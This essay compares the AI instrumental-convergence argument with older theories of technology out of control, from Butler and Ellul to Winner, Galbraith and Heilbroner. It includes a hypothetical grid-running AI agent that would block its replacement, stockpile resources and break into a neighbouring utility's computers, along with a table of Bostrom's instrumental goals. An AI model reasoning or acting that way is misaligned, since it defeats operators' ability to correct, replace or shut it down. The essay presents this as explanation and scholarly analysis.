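# Instrumental convergence and older theories of technology out of control

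## What does it mean to say that technology is out of control?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources, help achieve a wide range of other goals, so many different agents are likely to pursue them. Since about 2008, AI researchers and philosophers have used it to argue that a capable AI system might seek power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, even if nobody asked it to.

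The fear that technology is escaping human control is much older than the idea of instrumental convergence. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) gathered versions of it from novelists, economists, philosophers and scientists. The physicist Werner Heisenberg compared the spread of technical civilization to a biological process. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the Nazi regime's crimes. Winner calls all such views "autonomous technology", the thesis that technology as a whole develops and operates beyond effective human direction. He examined the thesis more than he endorsed it, and he admitted that it looks bizarre on its face.

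People who say "technology is out of control" can mean quite different things. They may mean that a whole society is undergoing technical change that nobody directs, that an organisation has begun to make its customers, suppliers and regulators adapt to its own requirements, or that a particular machine is pursuing a goal its makers did not want. A person can believe any one of these without the others. An electricity system that keeps expanding can illustrate all three.

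### A grid that nobody steers

American electricity consumption grew by 12 percent a year from 1900 to 1920 and by about 7 percent a year from 1920 to 1973, a rate that doubles consumption roughly every decade. Hirsh and Sovacool, in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*, trace the growth to a feedback loop. Bigger steam turbines made power cheaper, which helped to sell electrical appliances, and these raised demand enough to justify still bigger turbines. In 2004 money, a household paid about 544 cents for a kilowatt-hour in 1892 and 10 cents in 1970.

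Electrical networks spread for a similar reason. Lighting demand peaks in the evening, factories and trams peak at other hours, and electrochemical plants draw a steady load. The historian Thomas Hughes explains in *Managing Change* that a network serving all of them can run its most efficient power stations constantly and save the less efficient ones for the peaks. So each neighbouring district is worth connecting. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, whose theory of technique Winner took as his starting point, used the same example. He argued that separate networks cannot stay separate for long, because independence costs too much and every technical expert demands that they join.

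On this account, many local decisions, each sensible to the person making it, together drive the growth. Nobody needs to have "a grid across the continent" as a goal. A change in the conditions under which people decide would stop the growth, and conditions did change in the United States. The efficiency of the best plants stopped rising at about 40 percent. Generating units above 1,000 megawatts had problems with distorted turbine blades and faulty furnaces. Then the 1973 energy crisis raised the price of fuel, and customers bought less. Over the next thirty years, consumption grew by about 2.4 percent a year.

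Politics can hold a grid back too. Early in the twentieth century, greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies, while Chicago had a single consolidated system. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, found no shortage of good engineers or equipment in Britain. But Parliament had protected the boundaries of local authorities, some of them medieval, and the power stations were divided along those boundaries. Ellul was right that the networks would join in the end, but Britain's national Grid needed an Act of Parliament in 1926, some twenty years after a bill to unify London's supply had failed.

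### A utility that reshapes its surroundings

The same history looks different from inside a power company. When Samuel Insull took over the small Chicago Edison Company in 1892, the city had 20 competing suppliers. By 1907 he had consolidated them into a virtual monopoly. As early as 1898 he was arguing for government regulation, because it would make a monopoly legitimate, reassure investors and protect the company from a municipal takeover. He judged this well, as state regulators had few resources to match the utilities' lawyers and consultants. Hirsh and Sovacool conclude that utility managers in effect captured the regulators.

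Managers also tried to influence demand. Winner pointed to power companies that spent millions advertising luxury appliances while warning the public of an energy crisis. He called the general pattern reverse adaptation, meaning that people adjust their ends to suit the available technical means. *Momentum*, an introduction to the concept in technology studies, describes how large systems absorb the parts of their environment they depend on, as when big companies buy up their smaller suppliers and try to control their workers' unions.

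Here somebody other than the public directs the technology. The driving forces are what an organisation needs to keep running (steady demand, secure fuel, cheap credit, friendly rules) and the managers whose careers depend on meeting those needs. Winner used "system" to mean the apparatus together with its people, who remain active and thinking participants.

An outside authority willing to act can stop such an organisation, and so can a rival. American utilities faced both, partly by accident. An obscure provision in a 1978 federal law gave incentives to small plants that produced electricity and useful heat together. These plants proved competitive, which undermined the case for treating the utilities as natural monopolies, and the managers lost much of their control. Employees can also restrain any company, because each step of its plans depends on people who can refuse, leak or resign.

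### An AI agent told to keep the lights on

Suppose a grid operator puts a goal-directed AI agent in control of the grid and instructs it to keep the lights on. A goal-directed system selects its actions by their expected effect on some outcome, and changes them when the way to reach that outcome changes. A backup generator that starts whenever the voltage drops isn't goal-directed, because it does nothing new if someone blocks its fuel line. A goal-directed system would look for another source of power.

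Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, asked what a sufficiently powerful chess robot would do if it chose its actions only by how much they helped its chess. A robot that is off plays no chess, so plans in which it stays on score higher than plans in which someone unplugs it, even if no programmer gave it a fear of death. Plans to copy itself onto other machines and acquire extra resources score well for similar reasons.

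The lights agent works the same way. Suppose it estimates a 99 percent chance of a year without blackouts if it stays in charge, and 97 percent if the operators go back to their old software. If its goal contains nothing except the lights, preventing the replacement raises its estimated chance of success by two percentage points, and nothing in the goal counts against doing so. The agent would also have reason to stockpile fuel, acquire spare turbines and gain access to the neighbouring utility's computers, since each could raise that chance further.

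Keeping the lights on is the agent's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Staying in charge is an instrumental goal, which it pursues because it helps to reach something else. People have both kinds of goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of filing a tax return, which few people feel any drive to do but which prevents trouble that would interfere with much else they care about. The agent is also an example of misalignment, a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its makers or users want it to pursue. The operators also wanted affordable bills, priority for hospitals and the freedom to change their minds, but the only goal they wrote down was keeping the lights on.

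Here, the machine's own choice of actions drives the process. To stop it, people have to change the goal, limit what the agent can reach, or switch it off, but a capable agent's plans may already account for these moves. Omohundro argued that such a system would treat barriers as problems to solve. Expensive fuel slowed the growth of the American grid because millions of customers had their own reasons to buy less. It would not slow this agent in the same way, because the agent's goal does not include cost. This argument assumes that the agent can foresee a shutdown and that its goal is as bare as the one in the example. People dispute how often real systems will meet those conditions.

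### Determinism is not the same as autonomy

Two older terms need separating, because critics and defenders both run them together. Technological determinism is a claim about causes. In Hughes's plain wording, it is the belief that technology is the ultimate cause of social change. Winner breaks the strong form into two hypotheses:

1. The technical base of a society is the fundamental condition affecting all patterns of its social life.
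2. Changes in technology are the single most important source of change in society.

Strong determinism depends on both. Winner found very few thinkers who held it without reservation, among them the anthropologist Leslie White. He also reported the standard objection that nobody can prove it, because climate, religion, markets and politics all affect a society and its technology at once.

The idea that technology is autonomous is a claim about how much control people have over it. In *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel distinguishes the assumption that technology develops by its own laws, with little room for human choice, from the assumption that its effects on society are deterministic. He reads Jacques Ellul and Martin Heidegger as holding both, but accepting one does not require accepting the other.

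The British Grid illustrates the difference between technology shaping society and technology developing outside human control. Charles Merz, the engineer most responsible for the Grid, told the government in 1917 that industrial leadership went to countries with the most advanced energy technology. This was a fairly determinist view, yet Merz then spent years on committees persuading politicians to build the system he wanted. If he was right, electricity shaped Britain's fortunes even though people directed its development. Conversely, a grid might grow with nobody in charge while family life and religion changed mainly for other reasons.

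Writers often add to determinism the idea that technology itself develops along a fixed course. Autonomy doesn't require this either, since technology can lack a fixed course and still have nobody steering it. Winner suggested "technological drift" as a better name for much of what he saw, in which many innovations interact in ways nobody anticipated and head for uncertain destinations.

Hughes used the term momentum to describe the growth of electric power. He meant that a mass of machines, firms, schools and habits tends to keep its pace and direction. Hirsh and Sovacool argue that momentum is neither determinism nor autonomy, because people can change it, though with difficulty. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) states, "The technology does not drive itself." In *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, Sovacool, Lovell and Ting extend the account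 beyond momentum to the phases named in the title.

An AI agent can be misaligned even if all of these theses are false. A country could choose its technologies carefully, even by referendum, and still install one agent with a badly written goal.

### From Butler's letter to the AI arguments

Writers mixed these claims from early on. Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter of 13 June 1863 to the New Zealand newspaper The Press, describes a social process in which people improve machines because machines are useful, and every day more people spend their lives tending them. Butler also predicts that individual machines will have a self-regulating power that serves them as intellect serves humans. But the machines he describes have no desires. "Ambition will never torture them," he wrote, and he expected them to treat people kindly, as people treat their horses and dogs. In the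 letter, humans lose their supremacy because they come to depend on machines, without any machine plotting to take it. Butler proposed destroying every machine at once, and added that if this was impossible, humanity's servitude had already begun.

The main dates after that are these:

- **1872:** Butler returns to the theme in his novel *Erewhon*, which he publishes anonymously.
- **1934 to 1967:** The American historian Lewis Mumford develops his account of machine civilization.
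- **1954:** Ellul publishes *La Technique*. An English translation, *The Technological Society*, follows in 1964.
- **1977:** Winner publishes *Autonomous Technology*.
- **1984:** Historians and sociologists meet in the Netherlands and set out the view that social groups shape technology. Their 1987 volume becomes a landmark of science and technology studies (STS), the academic field that studies how people make, use and give meaning to science and technology. Much of STS defines itself against determinism.
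- **2000:** Bill Joy, chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, warns that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could destroy humanity.
- **2008:** Omohundro presents the chess robot at a conference in Memphis.
- **2012:** Bostrom formulates the "instrumental convergence thesis". Philosophers have since disputed it, among them J. Dmitri Gallow, who tests it with the tools of decision theory.

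Winner and the AI researchers differ more than their shared phrase suggests. Winner read the living machines of fiction as symbols of human powers that people had handed over to their devices, and he called the literal reading a mistake of "vulgar science fiction films". Omohundro's argument is about actual machines, but it requires only that they select actions, not that they be alive. Showing that machines have no will of their own therefore doesn't refute Winner, who never said they had one, and may not refute Omohundro either.

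Winner also quotes an objection from Seymour Melman, a critic of the Pentagon's management of weapons production: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." The objection is useful in the case of Insull's company, because a critic who accepts it will look for the managers. In the case of the unsteered grid, there may be no managers to find. Someone did give the AI agent its instruction, but naming that person does not settle whether he or she can still take it back. A rebuttal of one of these claims may therefore not refute the others.

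## How did Ellul and other mid-century writers think technology escaped human choice?

Jacques Ellul, who taught the history of law and institutions at the University of Bordeaux, published *La Technique* in 1954 to little notice in France. He argued that people still govern individual machines but have lost control of the whole complex of efficient methods they live by. According to *Confronting the Technological Society* (Matlack 2015, The New Atlantis), Ellul came to this view through Marx, whom he discovered during the Depression while his father was out of work. He kept Marx's interest in the material conditions of life but thought capital was no longer the main fact about society. A short spell on the Bordeaux city council then persuaded him that politicians can do very little against a bureaucracy.

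Ellul defined technique as the totality of rational methods that have "absolute efficiency", for their stage of development, in every field of human activity. This includes machines, but also filing systems, advertising campaigns and police procedures. Elwell (2026), in *Technique and Control*, divides the concept into devices, organisations and a habit of valuing calculation and control, and describes how each strengthens the others. For example, a new machine requires managers to coordinate the work around it, and managers who think in terms of output per hour look for more machines.

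People have used techniques since they first struck flints to get a spark, but Ellul thought the role of technique changed from the late eighteenth century onward, as Heystee (2023) explains in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*. Before then, people used techniques in only a few areas of life, made little effort to perfect them, and seldom learned those of distant communities, so they could fit a technique to the life they already wanted. Then five conditions coincided: long technical experience, a growing population, a suitable economy, a society loose enough to rearrange, and a clear intention to exploit technical possibilities. Ellul thought this happened by chance and wasn't where history had always been heading, but that people could no longer easily get out.

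### From calculation to acceleration

Ellul built his case from six characteristics of modern technique. (He also listed rationality and artificiality, but passed over them as too familiar to need discussion.)

Automatism is Ellul's term for how people choose a technical method. He thought that once engineers have measured two methods and found that one produces more with less, they have nothing left to decide, just as nobody decides that 4 is greater than 3. Somebody can still pick the worse method out of loyalty or taste, but that isn't a technical choice. Few people regret choosing by calculation, because it helps armies win wars and factories produce more goods.

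The comparison with arithmetic is a little too simple, because someone has to choose what to measure. A dairy manager comparing two bottling lines gets one answer if the measure is cost per bottle. The ranking may change if the manager also counts injuries, noise or the jobs of the people on the line, and no calculation can settle which of these to count. Ellul could reply that the manager has no real say in this either, because the owners, the bank and the rival dairy all go by cost per bottle. That is a good reply, but it depends on pressure from other people rather than on arithmetic.

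When calculation succeeds, people apply it more widely, and each new method creates problems that they then treat as technical. Ellul called this self-augmentation. Cars brought congestion and pollution, and engineers responded with ring roads, traffic signals and catalytic converters, each of which needed further work. The process speeds up because each new method usually causes problems in several fields at once. Ellul thought that individual inventors, money and schooling had little effect on it, and wrote that "the preceding technical situation alone is determinative."

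Heystee applies Ellul's argument to AI. On this reading, programmers developed image recognition and language processing because earlier computing had produced more data than anyone could handle, and curiosity and financial incentives had little to do with it. But someone had to hire the programmers, and the owners of the data did so because they expected to gain from sorting it. Elwell objects more generally that Ellul plays down what firms and governments contribute, and points to the early electronic computer ENIAC, which grew out of the Allied armies' need for ballistic calculations in the Second World War. Earlier technique had left gunners with a problem too big for people with desk calculators, but it was solved in the 1940s because the military paid for the work.

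### The bomb and the power station

Ellul denied that people can keep the good techniques and drop the bad, as many hope to do. He held that all techniques form a single whole from which nobody can remove parts at will, a characteristic his translator called monism. He also held that techniques are linked by necessity, because each one creates a need for others. More productive machines required new commercial methods to sell what they made. Workers then had to live near the factories, and crowded cities required urban planning and mass amusement to make them bearable. Governments and employers needed further methods to keep production and consumption in balance, and schools to train the workforce.

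Ellul also used monism to answer people who say that everything depends on how we use technology. For him, a technique already is a way of using something. A man who runs over his neighbour on purpose has stopped practising the technique of driving, rather than put it to bad use. So people can't keep a technique and change its use to a nobler one.

Ellul used atomic energy as his test case. He argued that people could not have developed nuclear power without first developing the bomb, because the technical problems of a bomb come before those of industrial power. Heystee reports that Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, supported this claim.

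The dates fit this claim, since the United States exploded the first bomb in July 1945 and a reactor in Idaho first generated electricity in December 1951, but the engineering fits it much less well. Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago had achieved a controlled chain reaction in December 1942, two and a half years before the bomb. A plutonium bomb needs a reactor to make the plutonium, so if technical reasons forced one of them to come first, it was the reactor. To build a power station, engineers then had to run a reactor hot enough and carry its heat to a turbine, and they could not learn how to do either by exploding a bomb.

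The bomb came first because a government at war, afraid that Germany would build one sooner, paid for it. If physicists had discovered fission in 1928 instead of 1938, power reactors might well have come first. Canada, Germany and Japan later built power reactors without building bombs. These cases don't quite refute Ellul, since all three countries drew on knowledge that other countries' military programmes had paid for. But his example supports only the narrower claim that, once physicists had published the discovery, each great power had reason to fear that another would build the weapon, so abstaining looked dangerous to all of them. That pressure came from rivalry between states, not from atomic research itself.

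### Universal and autonomous

Ellul thought technique had become universal in two senses. It had spread across the world, so that ships, ports and railways looked much the same everywhere, and where methods still differed, the reason was climate or resources, no longer custom. It had also spread into every part of life, so that even a painter or a novelist depended on methods of finance and communication to reach the public.

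The last characteristic on Ellul's list is autonomy, by which he meant two things. The first is practical, that technical progress now determines economic and political conditions rather than the reverse. He thought the spread of automation in industry and the armed forces illustrated this, because people automated because they could and the economic and political reasons came afterwards. The second is moral, that people doing technical work accept only technical standards for judging it. Heystee observes that Ellul made little effort to prove autonomy separately because he thought it followed from the other five characteristics.

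Very few people experience any of this as defeat. In Heystee's account most are willing contributors, because their education has taught them to value efficiency and to choose ends that suit it. Matlack, in The New Atlantis, gives the example of standardised tests in American schools. Once the tests are in place, teachers and officials work on raising scores, and the question of what education is for moves out of sight. (This is close to what Winner later called reverse adaptation.)

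### What is left without an agent called technique?

Ellul made his theory easy to dismiss by writing about technique as if it were an agent that elicits, tolerates, refuses and judges. He sent a summary of his argument to a 1962 conference on technology in Santa Barbara, where the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of it but complained that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster". Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, thought the concept of technique too broad. Later critics extended Ong's complaint to the older theorists in general, accusing them of reification, or mistaking a pattern of human action for a thing that acts.

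Heystee, who wants to use Ellul against writers such as Bostrom, denies that Ellul literally meant that technique acts, since technique exists only as people practise it or machines carry it out. Where Ellul describes technique doing something, Heystee tries to describe people performing technical operations instead, but admits that this doesn't always work, especially for technique's autonomy. This exception matters because autonomy is the conclusion Ellul wanted to reach.

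Most of the theory still holds when it is restated with people as the only agents. People who share a measure choose the method that scores best on it. When that method causes problems, they look for a technical remedy because they are technicians. A city that wants one method has to accept the others it depends on. Firms and armies that hold back lose to those that don't, and schools and employers favour people who take all this for granted. Together, these steps explain how a society can end up organised in a way that nobody in it chose, and why replacing one manager with a kinder one changes so little.

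The word "cannot" is harder to defend. Ellul wrote that technique "accepts no limitation". Restated as a claim about people, this means that those who do technical work seldom accept limits from outside, and "seldom" is a matter of degree. Parliament did hold British electricity inside old municipal boundaries for decades, which made it somewhat less efficient. What remains of autonomy is a claim about how much people lose by choosing a less efficient method, and who bears the loss. The loss will be large where competition is fierce and small where a law or a monopoly shelters people from competition.

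The restated theory is still worth knowing, and historians could check it country by country. But competition and shelter from it are economic and political facts, so under this version economics and politics have the influence that Ellul denied them. The theory explains why a society drifts towards efficiency when nobody makes a special effort to stop it, but it doesn't show that such an effort must fail.

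Ellul may not have minded this as much as his prose suggests. He accepted that if enough individuals took a stand, they might change the direction of society in ways nobody could foresee, and he himself campaigned to protect a stretch of coast from mass tourism.

### Mumford and Marcuse look for the beneficiaries

Two contemporaries described much the same society as Ellul but gave a central role in it to people with interests. Lewis Mumford argued in *The Myth of the Machine* (1967) that the first great machine was made of people. Egypt's kings organised labourers, overseers and scribes into a workforce that could build a pyramid with ramps, sledges and levers. Mumford called this kind of organisation a megamachine. It required a ruler obeyed as a god, priests who guarded the necessary knowledge, and officials who passed orders down without altering them. He thought modern states had rebuilt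 it, with nuclear weapons in place of the pyramids and scientists in place of the priests.

Mumford thought the megamachine was driven more by the ruler's appetite for power over people than by efficiency. A pyramid, for example, was hardly an efficient way to meet any need of the people who hauled the stones. He was also much more hopeful than Ellul. A machine made of people stops when enough of them walk away, and he thought they could do so once they stopped believing it was irresistible. But he recognized that people stay because modern megamachines give comforts to those who cooperate, which he called a bribe. A person who refuses the bribe alone loses a livelihood without stopping the machine, so disbelief is probably not enough unless people leave together.

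The philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who had left Germany for the United States, called his version technological rationality. He meant a habit of asking only how well the means serve the given ends, and no longer asking who set those ends. In a 1941 essay he described a motorist who plans a trip from highway maps. Towns and mountains become obstacles to get around, signs point out what to look at, and someone has already put the parking space where the view is best. The driver acts reasonably throughout while making almost no decisions.

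Ellul could have written that passage, but Marcuse was a Marxist, and in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) he argued that this kind of reasonableness serves the people who already run the economy. He thought the same machines could free everyone from most toil if society had different purposes. Ellul did not expect a change of owners to bring that freedom. Marcuse was gloomier than Mumford about resistance because he believed comfort had reconciled the working class to the system. He looked to people the system had left out, such as the unemployed and persecuted minorities, but did not promise that they would succeed.

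### White's layers

The anthropologist Leslie White left much less room for interests of any kind. He described every culture as three layers, with technology at the bottom, social organisation in the middle and ideas on top. Influence runs mostly upwards. What drives the bottom layer, as New World Encyclopedia's *Leslie White* summarises it, is progress in harnessing energy. White put this as a formula:

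C = E × T

E is the energy people harness per head per year, T is the efficiency of the tools they use to put it to work, and C is the resulting degree of cultural development. If a people doubles its energy per head by taking up draught animals, and its tools remain as efficient as before, C doubles.

Ellul thought that people had once fitted techniques to their lives but lost this ability around 1800. White thought they had never had it, and titled one essay "Man's Control over Civilization: An Anthropocentric Illusion". He accepted that an established social order can hold technology back for a long time, but he saw this as one part of culture acting on another and thought individual choice made no difference to the outcome.

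White had no independent way to measure C. If energy use serves as the measure, the formula is true by definition and explains nothing. If C is supposed to cover how people live, counterexamples are easy to find. Americans and Saudis use comparable amounts of energy per head, but their governments, family law and religious life are very different. White's account may still explain the broad difference between foragers and industrial societies over thousands of years, but it doesn't show what a particular country has to accept.

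### Heilbroner's fixed sequence

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) considered how much of this could be defended. He started from Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you feudal lords and the steam-mill gives you industrial capitalists, and asked whether inventions come in a fixed order and whether a given technology imposes a given kind of society. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits the article with renewing the debate over determinism among historians of technology.

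Heilbroner believed that there is a fixed order, at least for technologies of production and for societies that care to develop them. He offered three pieces of evidence:

- Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time.
- Technology rarely leaps. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to extract power from the atom in 1700.
- Scientists can predict in general terms what will be possible 25 or even 50 years ahead.

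He also gave two deeper reasons. People can't build what exceeds their knowledge or their industrial skill. Hero of Alexandria made a steam engine in antiquity, but only as a toy. People couldn't build a useful one until metalworkers could cast large iron cylinders accurately, and even then James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make the piston fit.

Heilbroner called this no more than a plausible case, and that seems right. His two constraints set the earliest date at which people can build something, but they don't show that anyone will build it or that only one thing can come next. He supported his view by citing a count of 21 basically different means of flying, arguing that independent inventions would hardly arrive in such clusters. The clustering does suggest a common cause, but somebody still had to choose among the 21 means. His constraints imply, as he said, that electricity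 had to come before nuclear power, but they don't imply that anyone had to build the bomb.

He was more careful about the social effects, and borrowed William James's phrase "soft determinism". A steam-powered factory needs workers who arrive on time and supervisors to coordinate them, whoever owns it. The Soviet Union called itself socialist but had a technical base much like that of old-fashioned capitalism, so Marx should have said that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. This is awkward for Marcuse too, since a change of owners had not brought a very different kind of factory, though Marcuse could answer that Soviet workers had only acquired new masters. Society also shapes technology. The system of interchangeable parts did not catch on in France and England, where it had too little support from the government or the market, but it succeeded in the United States, which had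 government support for it, expensive labour and no guilds.

Heilbroner thought technology feels like an outside force because of the market. Under capitalism, firms adopt whatever is profitable, the effects spread through the economy without anyone's approval, and for a long time the ideology of laissez-faire discouraged governments from softening them. Technical change therefore seemed "automatic". He thought this was specific to a period in which people had released the forces of technical change but had only rudimentary agencies to guide them. He expected the problem to last until the public gained far more control over technology than it had in 1967.

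Heilbroner's argument is nearly the same as the restated version of Ellul's, but it identifies the competitive pressure and places it in a particular historical period. The two men disagree about the remedy. Ellul counted planning among the techniques, so he would expect a ministry that took over from the market to keep choosing the most efficient method. Heilbroner partly conceded this when he added that a socialism devoted to maximising production or minimising costs would have the same trouble as capitalism. Public control would help only if the public wanted something other than output and could hold its officials to that goal, and Heilbroner did not explain how it might do so.

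## Did the older theories already describe systems that seek power and resources?

Heilbroner hoped that the public would one day control technology. Winner thought this would be hard, because large technical organisations often gain influence over the people who are supposed to control them. His *Autonomous Technology* describes utilities, arms makers and a space agency whose staff work to secure supplies, money, favourable laws and a reason for the organisation to continue. Three decades later, AI researchers predicted much the same behaviour for machines. But they expected the machines to preserve their original goals, whereas Winner's organisations change theirs to suit the means they already have.

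### From dependence to control

Winner starts from the ordinary idea of a tool, in which somebody wants a result, chooses a means, uses it, and compares the outcome with what they wanted. He accepts that every technology begins with a purpose, but he thinks hardly anyone follows a large system through all of these steps. A household that buys electricity doesn't help design the power stations or decide what they are for. It also depends on the power company far more than the company depends on it, since losing one customer would barely affect the company.

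A company depends on fuel, credit, skilled staff and other companies, and losing any of these may bring it to a halt. Winner called such a breakdown apraxia, after the medical term for an inability to make coordinated movements, and gave the 1965 blackout on the American East Coast as an example. Managers therefore have good reason to worry about anything they need but do not control, and they try to bring it inside the organisation or at least make it predictable.

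The economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1967), in *The New Industrial State*, explains why this pressure grew as technology advanced. When Ford began making cars, only days passed between committing the materials and finishing the car. Its machinery and materials were not specialised, so it could buy them on the open market. By the time of the Ford Mustang in the 1960s, the company had to commit specialised machinery long before it sold any cars, so it needed to know in advance that the parts, skilled workers and buyers would be there. Galbraith called the work of ensuring this "planning". *The New York Review of Books* pointed out that this is not planning in the reformer's sense, since each corporation is mostly trying to secure a stable environment for itself.

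Winner argues that an organisation also depends on whoever sets its purpose. Voters can change their minds, a legislature can cut the budget, and customers can stop wanting the product. Managers see these as risks, much like a fuel shortage, and can try to control them in the same way. When they do, the organisation's own staff begin to shape its purpose, so it no longer guides the organisation from outside.

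This is reverse adaptation on a large scale. Winner also found it in small things, such as speed-reading courses, which measure success in words per minute and leave no time to think about the book.

The argument shows why managers would benefit from controlling their organisation's purpose, but not that they can. The owner of a village bakery, for example, faces plenty of uncertainty but has little influence over Parliament. Winner's theory therefore applies only to organisations with enough money, information and allies to influence the people above them. He described five patterns in their behaviour.

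### Markets, regulators, missions, needs and crises

In textbook economics, customers control a firm because they can buy from somebody else. Winner thought that large firms had mostly escaped this control, and he took from Galbraith three methods by which they did so:

- A firm can buy its source of supply or its sales outlets. An oil company that owns its wells no longer has to bargain over the price of crude oil. It still has to pay for drilling equipment, but a change in that price matters much less.
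- A firm can use its size to dictate prices and quantities to smaller suppliers and customers.
- Two firms can sign a long contract that fixes prices and quantities in advance. Winner thought that contracts with the state were the most stable and desirable of these.

Each of these methods carries risk. Galbraith mentions Wheeling Steel, whose ore contracts prevented it from buying less when sales fell around 1960 and tied it to outdated ore while its competitors moved to better kinds. Size also helps a firm survive its mistakes. General Dynamics narrowly survived a $425 million loss on jet airliners while earning about $2 billion a year from products including missiles, submarines and telephones.

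When customers can't control a firm, the government is supposed to. Winner replied that railways, oil companies, and food and drug producers had, like the utilities, gained influence over the agencies that regulated them. He cited the millions Standard Oil spent fighting pollution laws, and the Food and Drug Administration's habit of letting companies put untested additives in food. But he thought the best examples were public bodies such as the Army Corps of Engineers, which could largely write its own instructions. Since public bodies don't seek profit, the desire for profit can't be the whole explanation.

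NASA is Winner's main example of an organisation looking for a new mission. After the Moon landings, it proposed a space shuttle, expeditions to Mars, Venus and Jupiter, colonies in space, and an aircraft that might take businessmen from the edge of San Francisco to Lake Tahoe. Winner noticed that every proposal rested on the argument that the country should not break up such a fine team of people and equipment. He summarised it as "Give the system something to do. Anything." He thought aircraft makers benefited from similar reasoning. They needed the contract for another bomber, and Seattle and Los Angeles depended on them, even though the country might not need the plane.

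Organisations can also create the demand they then meet, mainly through advertising. Winner's complaint was that the resulting desires came largely from the firms selling the products, so they could not serve as an independent check on what those firms made. He did not call these needs false. Somebody who wants an automatic garage-door opener really does want one. According to the profile *John Kenneth Galbraith*, the economist Friedrich Hayek had objected to a similar argument of Galbraith's by saying that if desires don't matter unless they are innate, then the whole of human culture doesn't matter either. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses learned desires, but Winner was asking who controls the firms, and a desire can be important without giving the customer any control. Winner is less convincing when he says that the deliberate creation of needs is much greater than in any earlier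 period, because he gives no measure of it.

The remaining pattern is to declare a crisis, either a threat or a shortage. Winner wrote that the US Department of Defense kept several threats ready, and that when interest in new weapons faded, it would discover a convenient "gap". Armed forces on two continents could each justify their growth by pointing to the other. In the 1970s energy companies announced shortages of gas, oil and electricity. Winner allowed that a shortage might be real, but the companies had most of the information about it. Outsiders could see that supplies were short but couldn't judge the causes or the alternatives, so they usually agreed to whatever expansion the companies proposed. Power companies combined this pattern with the creation of needs when they advertised appliances during the energy crisis. Winner called the combination "double reverse adaptation".

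### How often does this happen?

Winner did not think the patterns were universal. He said that organisations sometimes serve purposes other people have chosen, and that they can also mix those purposes with ones they promote themselves. He hypothesised that reverse adaptation would become more important as large systems spread. He suggested testing this by working out how much of the federal budget, or of each dollar consumers spend, goes to purposes people chose independently rather than purposes the organisations promoted, but he did not do this himself.

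Some of Winner's own examples turned out badly for the organisations behind them. He listed the American supersonic airliner and the anti-missile programme among the projects that their makers had promoted in this way. Congress had already stopped funding the airliner in 1971, and the United States shut its only anti-missile site in 1976, a few months after it became fully operational. NASA got its shuttle, but it also cancelled three planned Moon landings, and its share of federal spending fell from over 4 percent in 1966 to about 1 percent in 1975. Winner had suggested that if society considers a system important, it will support any new purpose the system needs to survive, whatever that purpose's value. That seems too strong. Agencies sometimes get the new missions they ask for, but their funders can refuse.

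Galbraith's claims about markets have also held up poorly. According to Skidelsky (1996), in *Whatever happened to the New Industrial State?*, critics complained from the start that Galbraith had exaggerated the power of the biggest companies and had never explained how their separate plans added up to a planning system. General Motors, one of his favourite examples, made about half of all American cars in 1967 but later lost much of its market to companies whose cars people preferred. Firms have also become less keen to own every stage of production. Langlois (2003), in *The vanishing hand*, describes a dramatic move towards specialised firms in both old and new industries. Managers seem to have wanted reliable supplies rather than control for its own sake, since they readily stopped owning their suppliers when they could get supplies more cheaply in other ways.

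Galbraith's son James, also an economist, defended the book in a foreword to the 2007 edition. He argued that the Japanese carmakers belonged to a planning system of their own, and that the American government rescued the domestic firms by negotiating limits on Japanese exports. The defense is partly right, since managers who had lost control of their customers could still get help from the state. But the episode also shows how much a strong rival can weaken a company's control.

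Winner used this kind of rivalry to argue against Ellul, who expected the state to eventually coordinate everything. Winner thought a country with many powerful organisations would be hard to bring under any single centre, because each organisation would resist.

### A comparison with AI agents

Bostrom listed five instrumental goals that he expected many intelligent agents to share. Three have some counterpart among Winner's patterns, and one conflicts with those patterns.

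| Instrumental goal of an AI agent | Why it would help the agent | Closest pattern in a large organisation | How close is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | Finding a new mission | Close, except that the organisation survives by changing its purpose |
| Resource acquisition | Energy, materials and computers are useful for almost any goal | Controlling markets; declaring a crisis to get funds | Close |
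| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | Market research, as part of controlling markets | Loose |
| Technological perfection | Better methods get more from the same inputs | None of the five, though organisations do value efficiency | Loose |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping its final goals unchanged) | A future agent with the same goals will pursue them | None; finding a new mission does the reverse | Opposite |
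| No separate entry | Friendly authorities could still be useful to an agent | Influencing regulators | An agent might do this as a means to the other goals |
| No separate entry | People who want what an agent provides may protect it | Manufacturing needs | As above |

Winner's patterns mostly involve influence over people, because an organisation gets nearly everything it needs from them. Bostrom was thinking partly of an agent too far ahead of everyone else to face serious opposition, which could take what it needed directly. He added that the case for endless acquisition is weaker when an agent has competitors of similar power, since they may already hold the resources. This is close to Winner's point about rival organisations.

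The two accounts differ most sharply over what happens to a system's original purpose. Suppose that in 1970 Congress had let NASA choose between keeping its staff, buildings and budget but switching from space to railways, and closing so that a new and better agency could explore space. Winner's account suggests that NASA's managers would have chosen the railways. An AI agent in NASA's position, whose only final goal was space exploration, would choose to close if it trusted the new agency to do the job.

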